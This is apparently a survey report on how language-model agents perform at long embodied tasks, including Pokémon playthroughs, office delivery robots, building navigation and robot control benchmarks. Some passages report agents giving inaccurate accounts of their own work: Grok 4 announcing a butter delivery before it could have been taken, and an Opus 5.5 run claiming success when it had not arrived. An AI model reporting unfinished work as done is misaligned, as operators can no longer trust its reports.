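Zenkri and Brock tested only OpenAI models, which they acknowledge are out of date. The closest test of newer models is the Puzzle Box task that Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) published in *RoboQuest* in October. A simulated robot has to open a wooden box, take out an object and stand it in a tray. A chain of four to six sliding bolts locks the lid, and some wrong moves jam another part. The model can make up to 200 decisions and receives three camera images before each one.

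GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 96% of attempts, Gemini 4 Argon in 90%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 72%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 70% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. In some versions of the task, a cover hides how the bolts block one another, so the model has to learn the order by pulling them, much as with the lockbox. Liu and colleagues tested four of the models with and without the cover, using chains of four and five bolts.

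| Model | Success, locks visible | Success, locks covered | Average decisions, visible | Average decisions, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 96% | 85 | 120 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 60% | 106 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 37% | 94 | 176 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 35% | 107 | 175 |

Opus 5.5 almost always opened the box when the locks were visible, so it could see and move the bolts well enough. With the locks covered, it had trouble learning from failed pulls. In 12 of its 26 failed attempts, it pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan. Astra needed more decisions with the cover but succeeded just as often, so getting stuck on this kind of box is no longer a weakness of leading models in general.

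Opus 5.5 had a similar problem with unfamiliar containers. It opened 90% of them when the instructions explained how, but only 45% of those it tried when it had to work out how on its own. Astra's rate fell from 100% to 70%.

None of these results shows whether noise would help a newer model. The cover hides information about the mechanism, whereas Zenkri and Brock's simulation gave false information about outcomes. Liu and colleagues didn't test the effect of such false information.

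Some evidence suggests that not every model gets stuck when given accurate written feedback. In *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026), a language model chose which part to try next on simulated cabinets with chains of up to four latched parts. It read the outcomes as text and succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 96% for a system built for the task and 72% for one with no model of how locks work.

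*TIDE* (2026) measured loops in five text environments, using a stricter definition than Zenkri and Brock's. It counted an action only if it was part of a cycle that returned to the same state and repeated the cycle immediately before it. Such actions made up 32% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's moves in a game about crossing a frozen lake, but at most 0.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's in any of the five environments. Gemini still completed only 43% of the tasks in the online shopping simulation, one of the five.

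## Playing Pokémon from the screen

An agent can finish most of the puzzles described so far within 200 decisions. Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game, takes tens of thousands. That is too much history to keep in a model's input, so the agent has to rely on its own notes and summaries.

The player walks a character through towns, forests and caves, and trains creatures called Pokémon to fight in turn-based battles. To finish the game, the player must win eight badges from gym leaders, get through a cave called Victory Road and win a final series of battles. The screen shows only a small area around the character. The story often doesn't continue until the player takes one particular action, such as talking to the right person or picking up a key.

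### What the harness supplied

David Hershey, an engineer at Anthropic, began working on the game as a side project in 2024. In early 2025 he started a public livestream, Claude Plays Pokémon, in which the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the game.

After each action, Claude received a screenshot and text that the harness had read from the game's memory, including the character's exact location, its items and the health of its team. An overlay marked the squares the character could walk on. Claude could press buttons or name a square on the screen and have a navigation tool walk the character there. Claude also kept notes in a knowledge base. When its history grew too long, Claude summarized it and the harness deleted everything but the summary. A second copy of Claude, the critic, then reviewed the notes for mistakes.

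In Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* (2025), Hershey says he supplied data from the game's memory because Claude got confused when it misread the screen. Claude also saw nothing between screenshots, so if the character bumped into a tree, Claude had to work that out from the next screenshot.

### How Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck

Mt. Moon is a cave on the way to Cerulean City, with a few levels. In its second run, Claude took 78 hours to get through it, according to Julian Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025). Poor perception was part of the problem, since Claude inched along solid walls looking for exits that could not be there.

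In the third run, false beliefs did more damage. Claude lost a battle, which sent it back to a Pokémon Center outside the cave. It concluded that it had already gotten through the cave and deleted its notes on the route. A reader's comment on Bradshaw's post describes what followed. The paths on both sides of the cave are called Route 4, so Claude decided it could follow Route 4 to Cerulean City without going through the cave. The name was correct, so Claude could make this mistake without misreading the screen. Whenever it wandered into the cave and made progress, it deliberately let its Pokémon faint so that the game would send it back outside, where it kept looking for a path that didn't exist. The critic eventually recognized the loop, and Claude reached the city after 69 hours.

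Claude's mistakes in Cerulean City were more varied. *Research Notes* (2025), by an anonymous programmer who followed the stream, lists several. Claude mistook the city's gym for the Trashed House, a ransacked house, and decided that the location data from the game's memory must be wrong. At another point it recorded the real Trashed House as explored without having seen the back half, which contains the way to the next area, and then searched elsewhere for days.

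The second run ended because Claude did not talk to Bill, a character the player must visit before the story can continue. Claude walked in circles, entered the same buildings and suggested that the game might be broken, but would not try anything new. False notes probably contributed. The reader who described the Route 4 mistake says that by the end of this run Claude's notes on its progress had become almost entirely false, and that it kept searching the southern wall of Cerulean City. Neither account mentions a misread image. The run lasted 35,000 actions, or about 140 hours at the pace Bradshaw estimated. He says an average person needs 26 hours to finish the whole game, though that figure comes from a website where keen players report their own times.

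All of this comes from people who watched the stream, and nobody counted how often each kind of failure occurred. Children get stuck in this game too. Another reader recalled being unable to leave the first room at eight or nine, which required standing on a carpet and pressing down.

### Three models with the same aids

*Research Notes* also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, using harnesses that differed slightly in how they gave each model text and images. All three had trouble seeing. In the opening bedroom, they usually walked straight to the bed or a plant, identified it as the staircase, and then wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the real one.

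The programmer kept adding aids, most of them drawn onto the screenshot.

| Aid | What changed |
|---|---|
| Grid coordinates | Claude could tell the navigation tool which square it meant |
| Labels that the model chose for doors and buildings | It no longer forgot where the Pokémon Center was, but a wrong label could mislead it for hundreds of actions |
| Blue squares on every place already visited | A slight improvement |
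| Red for blocked squares and cyan for open ones | Fewer attempts to walk through tables, but models still took open ground for buildings |
| Hints from a second model | They often ended loops, but sometimes repeated the first model's mistakes |

The blue squares helped Claude more in a forest maze after the programmer told it to use them for a "depth-first search", a programming term for following one path to its end before trying the next. Claude already had the information but needed a method for using it. It made a credible attempt, then gave up just before the exit.

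o3 was the best of the three at keeping track of its history, and this sometimes hurt it. Early in the game, it recorded the Poké Balls in a laboratory as being two squares to the left of where they were. It then spent hundreds of actions in the wrong spot, although the screen showed nothing there. Claude was better at noticing that an earlier statement of its own was wrong. The programmer ran each model only a few times and published no success rates, so these are impressions rather than measurements.

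### How a false note keeps an agent stuck

A misread screenshot does little harm by itself, because the agent gets another chance with the next one. Suppose an agent reads a door's position correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. If it looks at every step, it needs 1.1 looks on average to get the position right (1/0.9). If it instead writes a wrong position in its notes and rechecks the note on only one step in 200, it takes 222 steps on average to get a correct reading (1/(0.005 × 0.9)). The mistake lasts 200 times as long, even though the agent reads the screen equally accurately in both cases.

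The clearest example comes from Qingze Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026). In an early trial, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It followed this note over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu gave up on the run. Hu then added an instruction to treat notes as past guesses and test them again.

*On getting unstuck* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, when asked about its predecessors' failures, named the same common thread, a false belief that a model had written down and then treated as true. A model's opinion of such failures is weak evidence, but this one matches what viewers reported.

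Having no notes would be worse. Claude Opus 4.5 missed an item it needed in an area called the Safari Zone, and much later used its stored notes to go straight back for it. In VisGym, models also generally did better with some history than with none. But a model must be able to readily reject a note when the screen contradicts it, and o3 and the small model lacked that ability more than they lacked memory.

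### The first Claude to finish

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to finish, in May 2025. It played Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red, and took 406.5 hours over two attempts, according to *SpeedrunBench* (2026). Its harness, built by an independent developer, gave it more help than Claude had. The harness marked which squares were passable, kept a map, and included separate agents for finding paths and solving boulder-pushing puzzles.

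Claude took another year to beat the game, and *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026) describes the later models' attempts. Opus 4.5 reached an office tower called Silph Co. in 29,000 steps and then spent more than 50,000 steps inside it. It needed a key lying on the floor, but it treated items on the ground as worthless. It usually failed to see the key, and when it did see it, it often mistook it for an unimportant character. It took 112,000 steps to get through a later building.

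Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. The puzzles there require pushing boulders onto floor switches. The article says that Opus 4.6 could not see the switches. A viewer disagrees in the comments, saying that the model noticed the odd-looking square but mistook it for an item or a decoration. Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but it deleted the note while tidying its memory. If the viewer is right, the model could see the switches well enough but failed to interpret them correctly and keep a record of what they looked like.

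Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish the game, in May 2026. Hershey had given it tools for zooming in on part of the screen and saving screenshots, and the harness also allowed longer sequences of button presses. But he had already removed the critic and some hints about how to interpret the picture. Opus 4.7 saw the switches in Victory Road without zooming in, so the zoom tool probably wasn't decisive.

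The model still misread the screen. It mistook a door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt and could not work out where to use its key, but it left to do something else and solved the problem when it came back. Earlier models had spent weeks on obstacles like this. Its readiness to leave also wasted time, because it abandoned other puzzles it could have finished. It was also lucky that none of its Pokémon had learned Dig, a move that earlier models had used to escape from caves, losing their progress each time.

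Nobody has run Opus 4.6 in the newer harness, so it is unclear how much of the final improvement came from the model rather than the harness. Comparing step counts doesn't answer this, because one step could now contain many more button presses.

### Screenshots and nothing else

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (June 2026) announced that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, from raw screenshots. The model had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with such help. Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps or attempts, or the cost.

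Hu built a similar harness and tested the claim in July, using a Chinese fan translation of the game. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the model summarized its history and the harness discarded the old screenshots. The model won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40, and Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns. This single run supports Anthropic's claim only for the first of the game's eight badges.

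Fable 5 also wrote a useful note during the run. After bumping into a ledge and finding the gap in it, it wrote down that the character can go down ledges but not up. It never got stuck on a ledge again in that game, although it did retest some walls.

Its written reasoning showed that it was using more than the pictures. At turn 78, it wrote that it would have to collect an item called Oak's Parcel from a shop in the next city, but the game did not mention the parcel until turn 219. It also correctly predicted which Pokémon its rival would choose and identified a minor opponent from his opening line. Hu had instructed it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon games.

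The same model did much worse in Pokémon Crystal, another game in the series. In 763 turns across three attempts from the beginning, it never got past Route 29, the first stretch of road. Hu concludes that Fable 5's fluency depends on how well it remembers a game, not how well it sees.

Two games are too few to support that conclusion. FireRed ran on a newer console whose screen has about two-thirds more pixels than Crystal's (240 by 160 against 160 by 144), so the pictures differed as well as the memories. In Crystal, Fable 5 also knew where it was going and had worked out that ledges are one-way. It tried gap after gap and recorded each failure, but still didn't get through. The problem seems to have been more with finding the opening on the screen than with lacking a plan.

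### Timing models against people

The livestreams differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), published in March, introduced a standard test that measures how long an agent takes to win the first badge in Pokémon Emerald. Agents receive screenshots and some data about the game. The game keeps running while a model thinks, so slow reasoning adds to the measured time.

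Karten and colleagues ran five leading models of the time in the same harness. It had a pathfinding tool, long-term memory and separate agents that handled battles, worked out why the player was stuck and checked whether a goal was complete. They also held a competition in 2025 in which teams built their own systems.

| Player | Time to the first badge |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
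| Heatz, competition winner, a small network trained for this game | 40 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Anthonys, the fastest team relying on a language model during play | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Deepest, a team using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organizers' harness | about 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organizers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

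Without a harness, leading models completed effectively none of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Only six of the 22 teams that entered reached the badge.

Both the model and the harness matter. In the same harness, Gemini 3 Flash was several times faster than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Deepest, using an older Gemini model, beat Gemini 3 Flash's average by 20 minutes, though this compares one competition run with an average of several. Deepest's harness included a guidebook with advice for each stage and pictures of the buildings to look for. Anthonys read the walkable squares from the game's memory and computed routes with ordinary pathfinding software, so the language model had much less to interpret from the screen.

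Heatz instead had a language model break the task into smaller goals and write a program for each. Heatz then trained a small neural network to imitate these programs and improved it with reinforcement learning. The network acted faster than a language model could and found shortcuts that were not in the programs.

### How much the harness and the walkthroughs explain

Differences in harnesses explain much of why one model finished Pokémon before another. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished a year before Claude, but it had more help. *Research Notes* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no clear advantage over Claude 3.7 Sonnet when both had the same aids.

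The harness doesn't explain the progress since then. Later Gemini models finished with weaker harnesses, including one in early 2026 that was comparable to Claude's and had no map or built-in pathfinding agent. Fable 5 finished with less help than any Claude model before it. If success had depended mostly on the harness, results should have become worse as developers removed parts of it. Hu's "vision-only" version still kept notes and summaries, and without them Fable 5 would have lost track of its progress. That may be part of why it got so far while the models that Karten and colleagues tested without a harness made no progress, although Fable 5 is also a newer model.

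A more serious objection is that models have read walkthroughs of these games, which are widely available online. An agent that knows what comes next doesn't need the kind of search that ended Claude's second run. The first Gemini run got further than an early Claude partly because Gemini remembered that a tree blocked the way out of Cerulean City and that the player could cut it down.

But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also been trained on text about the game. Hershey told Engadget that it had learned the gym leaders' names and their order. In *Research Notes*, all three models had learned that the player meets Professor Oak in the grass north of the first town, yet they often mistook his assistant in the laboratory for him and spent hundreds of actions on the mistake. So general knowledge of the plot was not enough to finish the game. Later models may remember more of the details, but they also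 see better, keep better notes and give up on failed plans sooner.

The completed games are good evidence that models have improved at carrying out a long plan from pictures, but much weaker evidence that they could form such a plan in a place they had never read about. Hu proposes testing Fable 5 on a version of the game with an altered map, where its memory of the original would mislead it. Another option is to use unfamiliar games, as the ARC-AGI-3 test does. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on that test.

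## Finding the way through offices and homes

Unlike Pokémon, a particular office has no published walkthrough. In October 2025, the AI-testing company Andon Labs reported what happened when language models drove a robot around the company's own office. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) is named after the test's main task, passing the butter.

### Delivering butter

The robot, a TurtleBot 4, is a wheeled base with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. Ordinary robot software built a map, tracked the robot's position and steered around obstacles. The language model only had to choose the next tool. The tools let it drive a set distance, rotate by a set angle, go to a point on the map, take a photo, dock at the charger, wait, or exchange messages with people in the office. After each movement, the model received new pictures and an updated map.

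Six models attempted six tasks five times each. Three people also steered the robot through a web page, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the tasks or the layout.

| Task | Best model score | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter (a bag marked "keep refrigerated") | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 100% |
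| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in hops of at most four metres | 60% | 100% |
| Collect butter, deliver it and return to the charger within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of the models, 40%, compared with 95% for people. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 37%, which is only one success fewer in 30 attempts, so the difference is weak evidence that Gemini is better.

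Some errors were about direction. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly picked out the paper bag for a closer look, but then turned 45 degrees to the right and lost sight of the packages. Turning 45 degrees to the left would have brought them back into view. Instead, it turned 90 degrees to the left twice, ended up facing 135 degrees away from its original direction, and wrote that it was lost.

Models also made errors by ignoring walls. In the kitchen task, they kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of what was in the way. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% success rate to luck, because failed attempts sometimes made the robot drift around a corner until the kitchen was within four metres. As with the lockbox, a success rate can include accidental successes.

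The models did worst on tasks involving people. No model noticed that the recipient had moved, although the camera could show it. Grok 4 announced one delivery and headed for the charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter.

### Twenty-five attempts to dock

While Andon Labs was still developing the test, the robot, controlled by Claude Sonnet 3.5, ran low on battery and its charging dock malfunctioned. In each round the model received the same instruction to redock, and each attempt ended in the same timeout error.

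Its first two replies sensibly listed the readings and recommended that a person check the dock. By the 21st round, the model was writing a fake crash report. The 23rd reply was a mock therapy session for the robot, the 24th was a play, and the 25th was a musical with reviews. All of these replies included the same readings: 19% battery, 14.11 volts, a current of −0.91 amps and a docking timeout.

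This action loop fed a text loop. The instruction and the readings stayed the same, so most of what changed in the input was the model's own writing. Each of the later replies had a numbered heading, the readings, jokes about them and a plea to technical support, which gave the model another example to continue. A filter for repeated phrases would have missed much of this because the model kept the same layout but changed the jokes.

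The many words like "anxiety" and "trauma" in the replies don't show that the model felt anything, because a model can produce such text by continuing a comic pattern it has already started. The practical fault was that the exchange continued without the remedy given in the model's first reply. A harness that alerted a person after three identical failures would have ended the episode early.

Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but its response did not escalate beyond that.

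### Following directions through a building

All six models in *Butter-Bench* date from 2025, and the best newer models navigate much better. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in July, tests fourteen models, including some from this autumn. In its main test, an agent follows written directions through photorealistic scans of real buildings.

The agent has two tools. One returns a picture from a forward-facing camera. The other carries out a list of up to 50 actions, each of which moves the agent forward 25 centimetres, turns it 15 degrees or stops it permanently. The agent has no map and can take at most 500 actions. It succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. The routes average nine metres.

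Over three runs of 100 routes, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 83.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 82.3% and GPT-6 Astra 75.7%. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, averaged 55.7%. The one person who tried the same routes with the same tools reached 94%. On a second set of routes, Astra scored 89% and a human tester 83%.

Zhou and colleagues examined one run in which Opus 5.5 completed 82 of the 100 routes.

| What went wrong | Episodes | Median distance from goal | Median actions used |
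|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong landmark or took the wrong branch | 7 | 10.1 m | 77 |
| Took roughly the right route but stopped in the wrong place | 5 | 3.6 m | 73 |
| Kept widening the search | 4 | 16.3 m | 448 |
| Ran into obstacles that the tools did not report | 2 | 7.9 m | 225 |

All 18 failed episodes ended because the model chose to stop. In 11 of them (the seven wrong branches and the four widening searches), it settled on the most obvious match for the directions and never reversed that choice. The right alternative had appeared in its pictures in 14 of the 18 episodes. The model turned back in only three, too late to help, and in one of those it had ten actions left.

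A separate copy of Opus 5.5 assigned these causes from the logs and pictures, and no person checked them. The distances and the fact that the agent stopped come from the simulator, so they are more reliable than the explanations.

### Ten pictures and a wrong stop

One failure took only ten pictures. The directions mentioned "the glass info panes", and the agent was in a building with an exhibition.

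In the second and third pictures, the agent has turned right from a doorway. A red carpet runs past a grey panel and a glass case of framed paintings, and the agent immediately identifies the case as the glass panes. The eighth picture shows a wooden door on the right and the carpet continuing to a far doorway with an exit sign. By the ninth, the agent has passed the case and is facing that doorway, which is the way it should go, but it then turns back to the left. The tenth picture is a close-up of the end of the case, where the agent stops, 9.5 metres from the goal.

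It had used 56 actions and had 444 left. Walking five metres through the doorway, turning around and coming back would have taken 52, so it could have made eight such checks.

This is an example of commitment without backtracking. The agent's first interpretation was reasonable, since a glass case resembles glass panes, but it then interpreted the rest of the route to fit the case. If a route has three branches and an agent chooses correctly at each one 90% of the time, it completes 73% of routes without backtracking (0.9³). If it notices and corrects half of its wrong turns, it gets each branch right 95% of the time and completes 86% of routes, even if it sees no better at the branches themselves.

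### Losing track of position

Self-localisation means working out where one is and which way one is facing. An agent without a map or position sensor can add up its own movements, compare what it sees with what it saw before, or do both. Adding up movements works only if the agent actually made every movement it counts.

In this test, the movement tool reports how many actions it has carried out, even if a wall blocked the agent. An agent that orders 20 steps forward but pushes against a sofa for eight of them has travelled three metres, while its own count gives five. The agent can discover the error only by taking another picture and noticing that the view hasn't changed as it should.

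Zhou and colleagues found that 10 of the 18 failures included blocked steps that the tool did not report. In the worst case, Opus 5.5 climbed the stairs, turned right as instructed and reached the open door of the correct room, where something at the threshold blocked it. From action 87 to action 191 it kept receiving the same view, while the tool reported every forward step as done. The agent wrongly concluded that it was still in the hallway, and stopped at action 192 without entering the room. Even a leading model can repeat a failed movement many times when the feedback wrongly implies success.

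Better position data alone did not help Opus 5.5 much. When Zhou and colleagues gave it software that estimated its position and drew a map from a depth camera, its average rose only from 82.3% to 82.7%. It reached 85.7% with optional suggestions of places to walk to, and 88.0% with both aids. Its three runs without aids varied by several points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, these results fit the failure table, in which wrong branches outnumber blocked movements, because an agent that knows its position can still misjudge which glass case the directions mean.

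Position errors matter more on a physical robot. Zhou and colleagues also used Claude Fable 5 to control a four-legged robot on 31 errands in a laboratory and an office. It completed 21, but the researchers chose the errands by hand, so this is not a general success rate. In one errand, the model commanded a turn of about 90 degrees and the robot turned only about 11. The tool's output showed the requested turn rather than the actual one. A robot that travels five metres on a heading that is wrong by 79 degrees ends up 6.4 metres from where it should be (2 × 5 × sin 39.5°).

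On another errand, the model turned while the robot's rear was still inside a doorway, where the camera couldn't see it, and the robot jammed. The robot had passed through the same doorway in a separate attempt with the same instruction. When told to turn right after two pillars, it turned after three because it lost count as they passed out of view.

### Seeing the sofa and sitting on it

In August 2026, Siyao, Gu and colleagues at Meta and several universities published *HumanCLAW*, a test meant to separate such errors from recognition errors. A model controls a simulated human body in 41 furnished houses and has to find an object, such as a sofa, and walk up to it. In 597 of the 1,218 episodes, it must also sit down.

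Every half second, the model receives one picture and a written history. It then picks a simple movement, such as walking, turning, stepping back or sitting, and sets its size. Other software turns the choice into full-body motion. The body can bump into walls and knock things over, but it can't lose its balance, so poor leg control can't cause a failure.

The test measures whether the target comes into view and whether the model notices it. The target is in view if it fills at least 100 pixels of a 512-by-512-pixel image (about 0.04%). It counts as noticed only if the model also mentions it in its written description of the scene. Gemini 3.1 had the target in view in 69.9% of episodes and noticed it in 64.9%, so it missed a visible target fairly rarely. It reached the target and stopped there in 42.4% of episodes, and sat on it in 16.8% of the episodes that required sitting, the best result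 of the nine models.

Siyao and colleagues, whose breakdown of failures pools all nine models, conclude that recognition is not the bottleneck. This is true of Gemini 3.1 but less true of Claude 4.8, which had the target in view in 55.7% of episodes and noticed it in only 32.6%.

| Stage | What went wrong | Share of the stage's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target (about 5,490 failures) | Searched without bringing it into view | 38% |
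| | Had it in view but never mentioned it | 23% |
| | Kept moving or turning within a small area | 12% |
| | Came close without turning to face it | 10% |
| | Kept pushing against an obstacle | 9% |
| | Started too far away or turned back partway | 9% |
| Walking up to it (3,706 failures) | Stopped too far away | 30% |
| | Arrived but never stopped | 20% |
| | Lost sight of it or found it too late | 17% |
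| | Kept pushing against an obstacle | 14% |
| | Moved freely but never reached it | 10% |
| | Claimed to see it after it had left the view | 9% |
| Sitting on it (513 failures) | Sat down on empty air | 58% |
| | Never tried to sit | 19% |
| | Sat on the wrong object or the floor | 14% |
| | Sat on it, then moved off again | 9% |

Across the three stages, about 3,300 failures came from misjudging the body's position or failing to notice an obstacle. About 2,100 came from poor searching, where the target never came into view. About 1,600 came from missing a visible target or claiming to see one that was gone.

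Fixed rules assigned these labels, so anyone with the logs could reproduce them. But the rules are strict: stopping 30 centimetres from a sofa counts as too far away, because the limit is 20 centimetres. With a limit of one metre, Gemini 3.1's score for reaching the target rises from 42.4% to 52.5%.

Siyao and colleagues call the missing ability "embodied self-awareness", an up-to-date estimate of where the body is and what it is touching. They acknowledge that the problem may be a missing sensor. People can feel a table against their leg, but these models had no sense of touch and had to infer every collision from pictures. The bodies were touching something other than the floor on 35% to 51% of steps. The legs and feet collided most, and a camera at head height seldom shows them.

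### Small models that keep repeating

The nine models in *HumanCLAW* often failed to stop when they should have, but not all of them looped. Persistent loops are still common in small models. In August 2026, *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues) tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on two household simulators. VirtualHome has tasks such as putting a glass in the dishwasher. ALFWorld's tasks, such as heating something before putting it away, require more searching.

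The model saw one picture at a time and chose one action for each. After a failed action, it received a message that the view had not changed and that it should try something different. A persistent loop means at least five identical requests in a row, or six steps of switching between two actions.

| | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VirtualHome:** tasks completed | 5.5% | 10.0% | 62.5% |
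| Failed requests repeated at once | 74.5% | 33.0% | 8.3% |
| Tasks with a persistent loop | 45.5% | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| **ALFWorld:** tasks completed | 1.5% | 6.0% | 26.9% |
| Failed requests repeated at once | 71.8% | 41.7% | 18.4% |
| Tasks with a persistent loop | 94.8% | 72.4% | 42.5% |

The larger models were much less likely to repeat a request that had just failed. In VirtualHome, the 9-billion-parameter model looped more than the smallest one, probably because the smallest model's attempts often ended early after too many impossible actions. ALFWorld also allows 55 steps, compared with 20 in VirtualHome, which leaves more time to fall into a loop.

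All three models ran at temperature zero, which makes repetition more likely, but their input included a growing list of past actions marked as successes or failures. Like Claude in the VisGym maze, they therefore had the information they needed to try something else.

Albinhassan and colleagues got rid of most of these failures without training the models. They had the model explore first, while a program kept track of the places it had inspected and could remove them from its options. A planner then worked from the list of facts the model had found. It has hand-written rules for what each action requires and changes. If *s* is the set of current facts, an action is allowed only if its requirements are all in *s*, and afterwards the facts are

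*s*′ = (*s* − facts the action removes) ∪ facts the action adds.

Everything else stays the same by default, which is the logicians' old answer to the narrow frame problem. The software blocks every token that would lead to a disallowed action, so the language model cannot write one. A search program then compares possible plans by how close they come to the goal.

With this help, the smallest model completed 94.5% of the VirtualHome tasks and 90.3% of the ALFWorld tasks. In ALFWorld, the largest model completed 95.5% of the tasks with both the rules and the search, but only 32.3% with the rules alone and 29.2% with the search alone. Most of the remaining failures came from exploration, for example when the model overlooked a fork that blended into a tabletop. The approach requires someone to write correct rules for every action, which is feasible in a simulator with a few dozen actions but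 much harder in a real home.

### Stopping too early instead of looping

Opus 5.5 typically failed the route test quite differently from the small models. It usually noticed that something didn't fit but stopped instead of investigating. None of its episodes ended because it ran out of model calls or time, compared with 8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

In 15 of the 18 failures, Opus 5.5 wrote in its closing message that it could not confirm it had arrived. In two others it wrote that it had not reached the goal, and in one it claimed success. One message read, "I never actually saw a bathroom, so I'm not sure I reached the goal". The model expressed doubt but still stopped too early, so the problem was not overconfidence.

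The scoring explains a few of these stops. An agent that runs out of actions fails wherever it is, so it loses nothing by guessing when few actions remain. But only four of the 18 failures came after more than 400 actions. In the other 14, the agent had over 200 actions left, and it had been instructed to stop only when it believed it was at the goal.

A better explanation is that avoiding repetition and recovering from a wrong turn are different skills. An agent can avoid a loop just by recognising that its last action failed and choosing another. Recovering from a wrong turn is harder because every action since then has succeeded, so no error message marks the mistake. The agent has to remember which earlier choice was doubtful, find its way back there and look for alternatives. Training that rewards finishing quickly could also encourage agents to stop early, but Zhou and colleagues did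 not test this.

A separate check before stopping might help. Before certain movements, *HumanCLAW*'s harness prompts the model with short questions about the current picture, such as whether the body has arrived. When Siyao and colleagues removed these checks in a test on 100 episodes with Gemma 4 31B, the share in which the model reached the target fell from 27% to 2%, and the average episode shrank from 78.5 steps to 47.5.

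Nobody has tried such a check on Opus 5.5's route failures. A rigid procedure can limit a strong model's performance. When Zhou and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 inside two older navigation systems that fix the order of every step, it completed only 65% of the routes in one and 69% in the other. A check that applies only when the agent wants to stop would interfere less, and the agent already identifies the weakest part of its reasoning in its closing message.

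## Controlling robot arms and legs

In the route-finding tests, the models chose where to go and other software controlled the walking. Walking is hard to control because every step shifts the body's weight, and only constant small corrections at the joints prevent a fall. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, published by Anthropic in July 2026) measured how much of this control language models can handle.

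Researchers gave twelve models control of several bodies, including a simulated humanoid, a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm fixed to its base. They also tried some models on a real four-legged robot. For each body, they varied the control interface, meaning the kind of command the model could give. A model's results depended on the body and the interface as much as on the model itself.

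### Four ways to move a body

With direct control, the model chooses every movement. On a legged robot, it sets the motors' forces, so each command for a humanoid with 29 joints is a long list of numbers, and the model has to produce the next list a moment later.

With programmatic control, the model writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A simple program for balancing a pole might set the push to *k*₁ × lean + *k*₂ × speed of lean. The model picks the two constants and adjusts them based on how the pole falls. The program then runs on its own, so the model doesn't have to respond while the pole is moving.

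A model can also train a controller. It writes a reward, such as points for every moment the robot's head stays high, and chooses a neural network and a training schedule. Software then improves the network by trial and error in simulation.

The last option starts from a pretrained policy, a network already trained to move the body. The language model only steers it, for example by setting a forward speed and a turning rate.

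| Interface | What the model provides | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Every movement | The arm completed 0% to 5.5% of tasks, and no model stood the humanoid up |
| Programmatic control | A program | Several models balanced the four-legged robot, but none stood the humanoid up |
| Training a controller | A reward, a network and a schedule | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview did best, but neither stood the humanoid up |
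| Steering a pretrained policy | Speeds and turns, or changes to proposed arm movements | Up to 54 out of 100 on navigation, and more completed arm tasks for every model |

The humanoid, a Unitree G1, never got to its feet from a collapsed position, although newer Claude models kept it upright somewhat longer than older ones when it started standing. The four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2 with 12 joints, was easier. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview balanced it for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show stable balance. However, Opus 4.6 could not stand it up from lying down under direct control. Some trials started with the robot on its back, and Opus 4.6 never got it up in those.

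Newer models improved mainly by learning from failed attempts. On simpler problems, such as balancing a pendulum, most models' first attempts were about equally poor, but newer models outperformed older ones on later attempts. Learning from failure is less useful on a real robot, where the first attempt may break something.

### Eighty-three commands a second

Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about one command every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is about 200 to 400 times too slow.

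A rough model of falling shows what this means. Suppose a humanoid's weight sits at a height *h* of 0.7 metres above its feet, and it starts leaning by a small angle *θ*₀ with its joints locked. While the lean is small, it grows as

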